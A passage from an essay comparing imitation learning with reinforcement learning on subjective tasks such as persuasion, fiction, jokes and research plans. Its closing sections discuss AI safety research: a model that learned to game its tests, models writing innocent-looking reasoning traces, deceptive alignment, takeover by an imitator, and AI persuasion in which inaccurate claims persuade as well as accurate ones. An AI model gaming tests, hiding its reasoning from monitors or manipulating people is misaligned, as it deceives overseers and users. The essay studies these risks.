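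The outcome measure was independent of the reward model, because it was the opinions of people who had played no part in training that model. But the two methods had unequal inputs. The reward model learned from six times as many conversations and was built on GPT-4o, which is far more capable than the small Llama. Using it also takes at least 12 times as much compute per reply. The demonstrations may also have been weaker than they look. How far a person's opinion moves depends on the person as well as the arguments, so some of the "most persuasive" conversations were probably with people who were easy to persuade. The reward model's training data has the same noise, but it includes failures as well as successes, and the model can average over many more examples.

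Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence did about as well as using the reward model. Across the experiments, that instruction added 2.29 points compared with telling the model just to be as persuasive as possible. On models that large companies had already trained extensively, the reward model added only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from.

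The reward model did better than SFT on persuasiveness, which the experiment was designed to improve, but it lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, while SFT raised it by 4.9. A developer who wants a model to give good advice might well prefer the SFT version.

### Rewritten story endings

*Retell, Reward, Repeat*, by Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), compares SFT and RL on a task closer to creative writing. One event in a very short story changes, and the model has to rewrite the ending to fit. They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters by SFT on endings written by people, and by RL with judge models. The rewards were based on the critic Tzvetan Todorov's theory of plot, in which a complete story moves from a settled situation through a disruption, its recognition and an attempt to repair it, to a new settled situation.

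In the final evaluation, Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers had kept out of training, judged the RL models' stories more logical, coherent and complete than those of the SFT models. People who compared a subset of the stories blind agreed. Gemini's ratings matched those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.40 respectively. Agreement that low leaves much of people's taste unexplained. The final evaluation also used the same framework as the rewards, which gives RL an advantage.

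This study is stronger evidence against imitation than the others because its demonstrations were good. Annotators who didn't know which endings people had written rated the human endings above those from all three starting models on every criterion. Yet SFT on such endings did worse than RL with judge models that agreed with people less closely than Gemini did.

One published example suggests why. A girl called Kimmy is on a trip to Paris, and in the changed version her plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The SFT model copied the original ending word for word, so the passengers went shopping and Kimmy was very excited. The human ending reused parts of the original ("see the museums and churches"), but as things she had wanted to do before she died. If human endings often reuse the original wording, copying it gives a low loss on most tokens, and the few words that make the new version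 consistent have little effect on the total. A judge that reads the whole story will mark the copied ending down because it contradicts the crash.

Results from stories of about five sentences may not hold for novels or even ordinary short stories. Gurung and Lapata's chapter experiment used much longer texts, but its fine-tuned baseline was weak.

### An exactly graded task where imitation won

RL doesn't always do better than fine-tuning in these comparisons. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built a set of artificial problems in which a model has to work out why a training run on graphics processors is failing. A program checks the answer and gives partial credit. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,200 demonstrations.

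In a pilot, one pass through the demonstrations raised the average score on hard problems from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of RL from the starting model reached only 0.314. The full experiment used two passes and 60 steps of RL:

| Training | Hard problems | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| RL only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.830 | 0.858 |

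After SFT, RL added about a fifth of a point out of 100 on hard problems, which could be chance, and about a third of a point on unfamiliar variants, which probably isn't. Sagtani and Garg think the gains were small because the SFT model's remaining mistakes were consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard problems it hadn't fully solved, its three test answers all got the same score, and GRPO can't learn from a group of rollouts with identical scores.

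The demonstrations were perfect because the program that generated the problems also generated the answers. The RL run was short, with 60 steps of 128 answers each, and Sagtani and Garg tested one small model with one random seed. They say that a longer run or a larger model could change the result. Even so, the result shows that comparing RL only with an untrained model can credit RL with gains that came from demonstrations. On unfamiliar variants, the whole training sequence produced a gain of 51.8 points, of which 51.5 came from the demonstrations.

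The quality of the demonstrations could explain much of the contrast with summaries and research plans, and so could the information available to each method. Sagtani and Garg's program grades an answer by comparing it with the correct values, which the demonstrations already contain, so its grades added no new information. In the Reddit experiment, RL used 65,000 human choices that SFT did not. Some of RL's lead on subjective tasks may therefore come from extra human judgement, which a developer could have used to improve the demonstrations instead.

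### Why RL can help without new information

Testing whether RL has an advantage beyond extra data requires giving both methods the same data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) did this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, using human comparisons of summaries. Their online method fits a reward model to the comparisons, generates new answers with the language model, and trains the language model on the reward model's ranking of those answers. Their offline method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The results bear on SFT with known-good answers only by analogy, because neither method is SFT, though Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies.

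In theory, the online method should have no advantage. All the information about quality comes from the people who made the comparisons, and a reward model can at best preserve it. The model being trained generates new answers, but the reward model labels them, so they add no new human judgements.

RL and DPO can produce the same result from the same preferences. Suppose people prefer joke A to joke B two times out of three, and the writer starts out equally likely to tell either. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts A's score log 2, or about 0.69, above B's. RL with a drift penalty of strength 1 makes A twice as likely as B, because e^0.69 is about 2. DPO skips the reward model and treats the change in an answer's log-probability as its score, so it also fits the data by making A twice as likely. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in general if the writer and the reward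 model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution.

They also prove a similar result for demonstrations. One proposed improvement on SFT trains the model to prefer the demonstrator's answer to one of its own. In its simplest form, this gives the same average update as ordinary SFT, because marking down all of the model's own answers equally has no effect on average.

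In practice, online training still won. Swamy and colleagues used the Reddit comparisons and Pythia, a family of open models, with the same starting point and the same optimisation method for both. For the online version, the writer produced 25 summaries of each post and trained on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o, as the judge, favoured the online models by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the lead stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of data. They then examined five possible explanations:

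| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A model's own answers are valuable training data in themselves | A reward model trained on the old comparisons labels them, so they add no information |
| DPO lets the writer drift too far from its starting point | Online training won even though both methods used the same safeguard against drift |
| More samples make a good solution easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped |
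| A reward model can learn from more varied data than a writer can | Online training still improved a DPO model when all the comparisons came from one model's answers |
| A reward model copes better with unfamiliar answers | It did, but it was also better on familiar ones, which needs its own explanation |

Swamy and colleagues accept that several of these factors may contribute, but they favour the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding a route from any position requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If judging summaries is similarly simple compared with writing them, a reward model can learn to judge them from fewer examples. RL then only has to search among the summary-writing models that would be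 best according to some fairly simple judge, whereas DPO searches among all possible ones, including many that fit the training comparisons by accident.

This explanation holds only if networks need less data to learn simple rules than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to learn both. A good deal of evidence supports this, though researchers disagree about the cause. The paper also found that a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries picked summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better. This fits the explanation, since one would expect it if judging summaries is easy.

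In two more demanding tests, the researchers tried to eliminate online training's advantage. In one, they cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing a summary hardly more complicated than judging it. Online training then improved on DPO by at most about 1 percentage point. In the other, they replaced human taste with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A judge needs the reference to apply that measure, and a writer that has it can copy it. Online training gave no improvement here, although a second pass of DPO gave a small one, so further gains were still possible.

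These experiments are good tests because the explanation predicted their results in advance, and the other explanations didn't obviously do so. They aren't conclusive, because a two-word summary leaves little room for one method to outperform another, and ROUGE-L is a strange target that a reward model may fail to learn. All the experiments also involve summaries, and most of the judgments came from GPT-4o.

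### When judging is as hard as writing

If the explanation is right, a developer shouldn't expect RL to beat direct training on the same data for tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one. RL would then add cost and the risk of over-optimisation for little benefit. The choice between demonstrations and comparisons would depend on which gives more useful information per hour of an expert's time. Swamy and colleagues also expect the gap to close with unlimited data, because a model could learn the right way to write from enough examples without a judge. For summaries, they saw no sign of nearing that point.

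Research plans may be hard to judge. An expert can quickly spot a missing control group, but deciding whether an original plan will produce useful results may take as much insight as devising it. Goel and colleagues addressed this by giving the grader a rubric drawn from the finished paper. When they removed the rubric specific to each goal and left only the general guidelines, the trained model's score fell from 29.7 to 20.9 per cent, still well above its starting score of 12.0 per cent. Part of the fall is to be expected because the final marking used the specific rubrics, but the result is consistent with the idea that much of the benefit came from making judging artificially easier than planning. This method works only for training on questions that somebody has already answered, and a plan with a better approach may earn no credit under a rubric based on one paper.

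For jokes, whether fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning may depend on what the grader has to recognise. Learning that a punchline should come last is probably easier than writing a good one, but knowing whether a pun will make people laugh may require most of what a comedian knows. Disagreement between raters makes judging harder still. A majority may prefer joke A to B, another B to C and another C to A, in which case no single score for each joke can represent their preferences.

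A developer can test for the gap in two ways before running RL. The first, borrowed from the summary experiments, is to fit a small and a large reward model to the same few thousand comparisons and compare how well they predict new ones. If the small one does about as well and both are clearly better than chance, judging is probably easy to learn. The second is to have the model write 12 jokes for each prompt, take the one the reward model scores highest, and ask people whether they prefer it to a random one of the others. If they don't, training against that reward model is unlikely to produce better jokes. The fiction experiments of Motwani and colleagues passed a similar test, though with GPT-5.2 as the judge instead of people.

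Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning or many turns of conversation, because writing gets complicated faster than judging does as tasks get longer. RL's advantage would then be larger for novels than for one-line jokes. They haven't tested this, and it assumes that a judge can still tell a good novel from a bad one after reading all of it.

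## Whether imitation can surpass its demonstrators, and whether that matters

People usually claim that a model trained to copy comedians can be, at best, as funny as the comedians. A simple proof in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) supports a version of this claim. It assumes that the model fits its training set perfectly and that each demonstrator was equally likely to have answered any given prompt. The model then gives every answer the average of the probabilities that the demonstrators would give it, so the average quality of its answers is the average of theirs. When the demonstrators differ in quality, this is lower than the best demonstrator's average. For example, if three comedians' jokes are worth 50, 60 and 70 points on average, the model's jokes are worth 60 on average.

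The proof assumes that the model chooses words with exactly the same probabilities as the demonstrators, that the training set is an ordinary sample of their work, and that each demonstrator answers every kind of prompt equally often. A developer can break these assumptions. To surpass the demonstrators, the model only has to give better answers on average than the best demonstrator does, and it can do this using only answers that the demonstrators could have written.

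### Averaging out mistakes

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely tokens when it writes. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it assigned to that token. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks the most likely one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict moves in games from the website Lichess, excluding players above a chosen rating. They rated each model on 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives the first model's rating as about 1450. Even a 450-point lead gives a player an expected score above 90% against the weaker player. At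 higher temperatures, the models did not surpass the players they had learned from.

Suppose weak players find the best move in some position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make one of six different blunders, each 10 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them perfectly also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the model plays the best move 73 per cent of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the best move, because that is the players' most common choice, with their blunders spread over six other moves.

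Much of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose games through occasional blunders.

Voting doesn't help when people make the same mistake. If all the blunders in the example had been the same tempting move, that move would have won by 60 to 40, and the low-temperature model would have played it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that the difference between 1500 and 2000 players isn't just random slips. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 training set were indeed less varied, although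 most positions after the opening occurred only once, so they couldn't be checked.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts. Each expert was right about 20 per cent of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. The model got more than 80 per cent of the facts right at a temperature of 0, but stayed close to the experts' 20 per cent at a temperature of 1.

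On a subjective task, voting helps with whatever good demonstrators agree on. Ten doctors giving advice about chest pain might each forget something, but rarely the same thing, so the most likely answer would probably leave out less than most of theirs. Comedians, however, try hard to differ from one another. If 900 good ideas for an airport joke each have a probability of 0.001 and the old complaint about airline food has a probability of 0.1, voting picks the complaint. A real model chooses one token at a time, which makes the result less predictable, but a low temperature still favours conventional answers and makes the model tell nearly the same joke every time. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no expert could.

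### Choosing the best answers

A developer can also train the model on the demonstrators' best work instead of all of it. Suppose the quality of comedians' jokes follows a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a curator picks the best of several jokes for each prompt. Then

average quality of the chosen jokes = 60 + 10 × c × k

Here k is how many standard deviations above average the best joke in the group typically is, and c is the correlation between the curator's judgement and true quality. For groups of 4, 16 and 64 jokes, k is 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34. The value of c is 1 for a perfect curator and 0 for one who guesses at random.

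| Jokes per prompt | Perfect curator | Curator with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 65 |
| 16 | 78 | 69 |
| 64 | 83 | 72 |

A model that perfectly imitated the best of 16 would average 78. If the 16 candidates were jokes by equally good comedians, one from each, the model would be much funnier on average than any of them. It would not be funnier than they are on a good day, since about one in 26 of their own jokes is at least that good. The higher average would still improve most products, because users care about the quality of the jokes they get.

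A correlation of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic. In the study of rewritten story endings, human annotators' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.40 with each other. If their errors were independent, each annotator would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their shared standard, and a curator with that correlation who chose the best of 16 jokes would get an average of 71. Adding curators helps more than adding jokes. If four curators each have a correlation of 0.5 and make independent errors, their average score has a correlation of about 0.76, which raises the result for 16 jokes from 69 to 73. With one curator, quadrupling the number of jokes raises it only to 72 and costs far more if people have to write them.

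Writing 16,000 jokes to get a training set of 1,000 winners would take about 2,700 hours at ten minutes a joke. Selection takes much less work where people have already written the answers, as on the question-and-answer sites that supplied part of LIMA's training set. The model can also write the candidates, and a developer can repeat the training on each new set of winners.

### Breadth and speed

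Demonstrators tend to write about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each score 90 on questions in their own field and 50 on questions in the other's, so each averages 70 on an even mix of medical and legal questions. If each writes 80 per cent of the training answers in their own field and 20 per cent in the other's, a perfect imitator scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82, on both kinds of question. It therefore beats both demonstrators' averages, even at a temperature of 1. If each had written half the answers in both fields, the imitator would have scored 70.

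Abreu and colleagues show that a model imitating two demonstrators can surpass them both only if the one who is better on a given question also tends to be the one who answers it. This can work even when people without expertise share a misconception, as long as they rarely express it. In their simulations, the model became highly accurate when there were enough experts who seldom wrote outside their own subjects, even though each expert knew at most 10 per cent of the facts.

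They also describe how a model could answer questions that no demonstrator could. If one expert knows where a company has its headquarters and another knows who governs that city, a model that has learned from both can work out who governs the company's city. This is the closest imitation comes to producing something new, and it would help with a research plan that needs both a statistician and a biologist. However, the demonstration used made-up facts with exact answers, and combining two facts is much easier than combining two experts' judgement about which experiment is worth running.

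Speed is another advantage that demonstrators can't match, and persuasion shows how large it can be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss a British policy question by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or a leading AI model, without telling them which. They measured how much further opinions moved than in a control group, who chatted with a model about something non-political:

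| Persuader | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56 returned) | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, they still trailed it by about 4 points.

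The models averaged 294 words per message and wrote each in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The models also made fewer checkable claims under these limits, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

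The researchers prompted commercial models and did no persuasion training of their own, so the experiment can't show whether the models' skill came from imitation or RL. But the result suggests that a model could surpass its demonstrators without writing better arguments. If each of its messages were as persuasive as an elite debater's, and it wrote five times as much in a fraction of the time, it would probably persuade more people.

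### Models trained on novelists' books

Fiction offers a test of imitation with exceptionally good demonstrators. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Both had to write up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. They received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the scene. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no deadline.

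In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed these instructions for 50 authors. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each copy to reproduce its author's passages from the descriptions. They left the test passages out of the training data.

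The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers then compared passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. They chose either the better-written passage or the one closer in style to a real passage by the author. The table gives the odds ratios, with the share of choices that went to the model in brackets:

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
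|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the person's, which makes preferences look larger than they are. A share of 58 per cent, for example, becomes (58/42)², or about 1.9. Trained writers showed a modest preference for the fine-tuned models' prose, choosing it 58 per cent of the time, with a plausible range of 52 to 63 per cent. They had chosen the prompted models' prose only about a quarter of the time. The paper gives the shares for the fine-tuned models, and the share for the prompted models is calculated from the odds ratio.

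Fine-tuning seems to have worked largely by removing the habits that make AI prose recognisable, such as clichés. A commercial detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The amount of training text made little difference, even though one author had published two books and another had 22 in the training set. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with $25,000 at the writers' rates. The model's text would still need a lot of editing to become a novel.

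The fine-tuned models never competed with their demonstrators, Atwood and the other authors, so the result doesn't show that they surpassed them. They competed with talented younger writers imitating those authors' voices, and a model could win while being clearly worse than Atwood at writing like Atwood. The result is therefore consistent with a ceiling at the demonstrators' level, but it shows how high that ceiling can be when the demonstrators are among the best in the world.

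The models also had help. The researchers regenerated any passage that left out part of the required content or copied the author's words, and they had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the final versions, while the human writers had no editor. The detailed instructions also meant that the models didn't have to invent a scene, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say that models can't yet sustain a coherent plot over thousands of words without human guidance. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so the result depends on just 30 pieces of AI writing.

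The study had no RL condition. But developers normally train commercial chatbots on human preferences, and clever prompting was not enough to make these three write prose that experts liked, while a modest amount of imitation was enough.

### Why the limit may matter little

The standards a grader applies to a subjective task also come from people, either directly or through a model trained on what people have written. RL can find answers that score higher than any demonstration, but a higher score still means the answer is closer to what the raters like. If the demonstrations are already close to the best that readers can appreciate, RL has little room to improve on them.

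The raters' taste may even be worse than the demonstrators'. General readers preferred the prompted models' prose to the trained writers' prose 57 per cent of the time, whereas experts preferred it 27 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have rewarded the clichés that the experts disliked. A developer who fine-tunes on Atwood's novels gets some of her taste without having to find raters who share it. (The general readers also barely agreed with each other, so a reward model would have had little to learn from them.)

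Expert-level answers are often good enough. Someone who wants advice about a tenancy dispute usually has no access to a lawyer, and would gain a great deal from a model that always matched a competent one. A company that needs thousands of clear product descriptions would gain as much from a model that always matched a competent writer. Reliability matters more than brilliance in such work, and averaging and selection both improve reliability.

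In practice, imitation usually falls short of its demonstrators. The models fine-tuned to write summaries didn't quite match the hasty summaries they were trained on, and the model trained on reference research plans fell far short of those plans. A developer with results like these needs a better way to reach the demonstrators' level before trying to exceed it.

RL is also limited, because it can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes writes. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small training runs with exact checks, has a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". If that is also true on subjective tasks, much of what RL adds is a better choice among answers the model could already write, which resembles selection. The evidence for this is weaker in large runs, where the model has many more chances to find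 something unusual and build on it.

### Where expert level is not enough

People can recognise better work than they can produce (the generation-verification gap), and a grader can turn that ability into a training signal. In the Reddit experiment, RL models trained on people's judgements did much better than their demonstrators, though those demonstrators were easy to beat.

Selecting from demonstrations uses the same ability, but the number of candidates needed grows quickly as the target rises. With the bell curve above, even a perfect curator would need about 460 jokes per prompt to raise the average to 90. In RL, the average rises during training, so a joke that was once one in several hundred can become common, and the grader can then reward something better still. Imitating a fixed set of answers can't do this. If a grader's judgement remains sound at that level, the limit on imitation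 is a loss for anyone who wants the best possible writing.

Some subjective tasks also have effects that a developer can measure, and a model can do better than experts on those measures. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years, raised it by less than 7 pence. A charity that could raise three times as much would want a model that did more than match its best canvasser.

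Measured effects also give the developer a grader that doesn't depend on taste. In the earlier persuasion experiments, a reward model trained on real changes of opinion worked much better than fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, which is a strong argument for using a grader if the developer wants the largest possible effect. But a conversation can have a large effect without being good. In the newer study, people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

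Immediate effects also don't always last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. A model trained to maximise the change at the end of a conversation might therefore far outperform human persuaders but achieve little that its developer cares about.

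Research planning is the hardest case, because human experts may be wrong about what is good. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes subjective tasks that people judge well, such as saying whether a picture shows a bus, from those on which "human judgement is systematically flawed", and puts much of research in the second group. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They would have written careful plans for studying it and given each other's plans high marks. A model fine-tuned on those plans would have learned to plan aether research, and so would a model trained by RL on those marks.

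None of the ways to surpass the demonstrators helps here. A vote doesn't cancel a mistake that everyone shares, and experts in a subject are the people most likely to write about it. Selection can make the data worse. If curators mildly prefer plans with a hidden flaw, so that their judgement has a correlation of −0.2 with true quality, picking their favourite of 16 plans lowers average quality from 60 to about 56. RL against the same curators' ratings would also tend to lower quality.

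Physicists eventually corrected their theory because experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with AI alignment research, where a mistaken conclusion that a system is safe could lead someone to deploy it and cause great harm before anyone finds the mistake. They also point out that combining evidence is itself a subjective task. Ten experiments with the same hidden flaw may provide little more evidence than one, and a reviewer who counts them as ten will be far too confident, even if each result is reported correctly.

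They see two possible remedies. One is to train models on problems that people can judge well and hope that the skill carries over to problems that people can't. The other is to help human judges, for instance by splitting a difficult judgement into easier ones, although existing methods don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share the same flaw. Both remedies apply to demonstrations as well as grades, because someone who judges plans more accurately can also choose better plans to imitate.

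To estimate how serious the problem is in a field, a developer can collect old research proposals whose results are now known and check whether experts' ratings at the time predicted which ones succeeded. If the ratings predicted almost nothing, the experts' favourite proposals will make poor demonstrations and the ratings will make a poor reward. Data on which proposals succeeded would then help more than changing the training method.

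## Whether imitation is safer than training against a grader

A developer might accept slightly worse jokes in return for a model that is less likely to deceive people. The LessWrong essay claims that imitation makes this possible, because the comedians who write the training jokes never look at the model's output. A model that could fool any human judge would gain nothing from doing so during training, since its loss depends only on the probability it gives to a joke that already exists, whereas RL would reward it each time it fooled the judge. The essay adds that needing a grader pushes developers towards problems that are easy to grade, which may differ from the problems the model meets in use.

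The argument holds only if people write the answers without the model's involvement. Suppose the developer instead has the model write 16 pieces of advice for each prompt and trains it on the one that a curator likes best. The loss is still the ordinary SFT loss, but the curator now acts as a grader. If one draft in ten flatters the user and the curator always prefers a flattering draft, 81 per cent of the new training answers will be flattering, because that is the chance that at least one of the 16 drafts flatters.

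### Replies to the essay

Commenters on the essay noted that policy gradients on text traces can optimize the same objective as backpropagation through vectors. So can evolution strategies, which try random changes to the model's weights and move towards the ones that help. If the objective is the same, any difference in safety has to come from which solutions each method tends to find. One commenter gave a deliberately extreme example in which backpropagation produces a model that simply writes jokes, while RL produces one that wants power and writes excellent jokes to get it. The commenter doubted this and thought the opposite might be true.

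The essay's author replied that the main advantage is not needing a grader, and did not claim that the other methods would produce less aligned models. That weakens the safety case for neuralese. JEPO and similar methods also train on known-good answers, but their traces are in ordinary text, so a developer can avoid a grader and still have readable reasoning.

Readable reasoning is valuable because a model can give the right answers on the training prompts for reasons that lead to bad answers elsewhere. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal had a model generate answers under one prompt and trained it on them under another. The outcomes were perfectly labelled, yet the model became more inclined to game its tests. Of the reasoning traces analysed, 50 per cent mentioned a test case, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent recognised that one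 of the tests was wrong. The model may have picked up its preoccupation with tests from these traces. A comedian's joke comes without a trace, so it can't pass on reasoning in this way, whether good or bad.

*Reflections on neuralese* argues that people can catch a large fraction of deception by current models by reading their traces. People would lose this check if the models reasoned in vectors. Some developers train the trace as well as the answer, to encourage good reasoning, but this can teach a model to write innocent-looking traces. The essay agrees that a reward model should not see the trace.

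### Cohen's case for imitating people

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his coauthor Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A highly advanced AI imitator should imitate people well, so it should be very unlikely to take control and then let everyone die.

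One of the six objections Cohen and Hutter answer, which they attribute to Krueger, is that an imitator that sees many competent actions might learn the rule "do this as well as possible", because it is simpler than "do this as a person would". Doing something as well as possible could include seizing every resource that might help. Cohen and Hutter reply that even the most thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success, so the simpler rule doesn't fit the training data. If a few actions did happen to fit it, the model would need one rule for those and another for everything else, which is more complicated than a single rule of acting as a person would.

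Another objection concerns deceptive alignment. Training might produce a goal-directed part inside the model that imitates people well to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original argument, by Hubinger and colleagues, was about RL agents. They doubt that it applies to imitators, for two reasons:

- The hidden part would need to understand that its choices affect the world after the computation ends. Assuming this makes its picture of its situation more complicated and doesn't help it predict what people will do.
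- During training, it would do nothing except approve the work of another part that does the actual imitating. They write that "a rock could do that", and they expect training to put the spare capacity to better use.

The point about spare capacity seems weaker. Training changes a weight only when the change affects the loss, so a part of the model that makes no difference on the training prompts might survive for a long time. Cohen and Hutter think it very unlikely that the hidden part could avoid being altered, but it could be altered without being removed.

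A critic of the paper objects that nobody has data on what people would do if they suddenly gained total power over everyone else, and that some people would surely abuse it. The critic still thinks imitation is likely to be safe, largely because it probably won't make an AI capable enough to gain such power.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability also stays below a limit with the paper's imitator in charge. This imitator can ask the demonstrator what to do, and needs to ask less and less often. Ordinary SFT has no such step, so a developer can't assume that the guarantee applies to it.

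The 2025 argument also depends on the demonstrators being human. But ChatGPT wrote the answers in one of the earlier imitation experiments, and Llama-4-Maverick wrote the reference research plans. A model trained to imitate another may inherit whatever the other model learned from its graders.

### Christiano's objection to copying

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RL from human feedback, considered a similar idea in an earlier blog post, *Against mimicry*. He describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. This is appealing because the copycat should never do anything the user wouldn't do, so it would attempt an elaborate scheme to take over the world only if the user would.

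Imitation can go wrong when a machine is unable to copy a person exactly. In Christiano's example, a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds on 95 per cent of attempts and knocks them over on the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. It never matches the person by stacking them slowly, but it matches the person 5 per cent of the time if it always knocks them over. By many natural measures, the second strategy is therefore the better imitation, even though the robot never stacks the blocks.

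A language model that can't write a comedian's punchlines might similarly lower its loss by copying the padding around them. Christiano suggests falling back on maximising an objective, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour, but that would bring back a grader.

### Rewarding the answer but not its consequences

In a later online exchange with Cohen, Christiano defended a restricted kind of RL he calls process-based. An overseer evaluates each action, perhaps after reading a justification or a debate about it, and the reward depends only on this evaluation, not on the action's results. For example, a research plan's reward depends on a reader's opinion of it, whatever the experiment later finds. Christiano thinks this is about as risky as imitation. He expects it to be more competitive, because he thinks imitation lowers performance and gives a model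 odd habits.

Cohen partly agrees, but he says actions can have consequences during the evaluation itself. If an overseer discusses a plan with a large group of people and AI assistants before scoring it, the model could learn to write plans that steer the discussion. He thinks changing the objective is more likely to cause problems than making imitators larger, though he considers neither especially dangerous.

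They also disagree about policy. Cohen wants governments to ban advanced RL, and he expects imitators to bring enough economic growth for countries to accept the ban. Christiano doubts that a ban on RL would prevent reward gaming, because a developer could still search for actions that a model predicts will score well, or repeatedly train a model on its own best-scoring outputs. He would rather limit the size of models and use process-based RL on smaller ones. He says he would quickly change his mind if evidence showed that process-based RL makes deceptive alignment more likely at the same level of ability.

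Most of the RL on subjective tasks in earlier sections is close to Christiano's kind, because judges scored stories and plans as written and nobody carried out the plans. The persuasion experiment differs because its reward model predicted how far a reply would change someone's opinion. Merely using it to choose among replies made the claims in the chosen replies less accurate. Process-based RL avoids rewarding effects like changed opinions, but it doesn't prevent flattery or over-optimisation, because an overseer can still be wrong about what is good.

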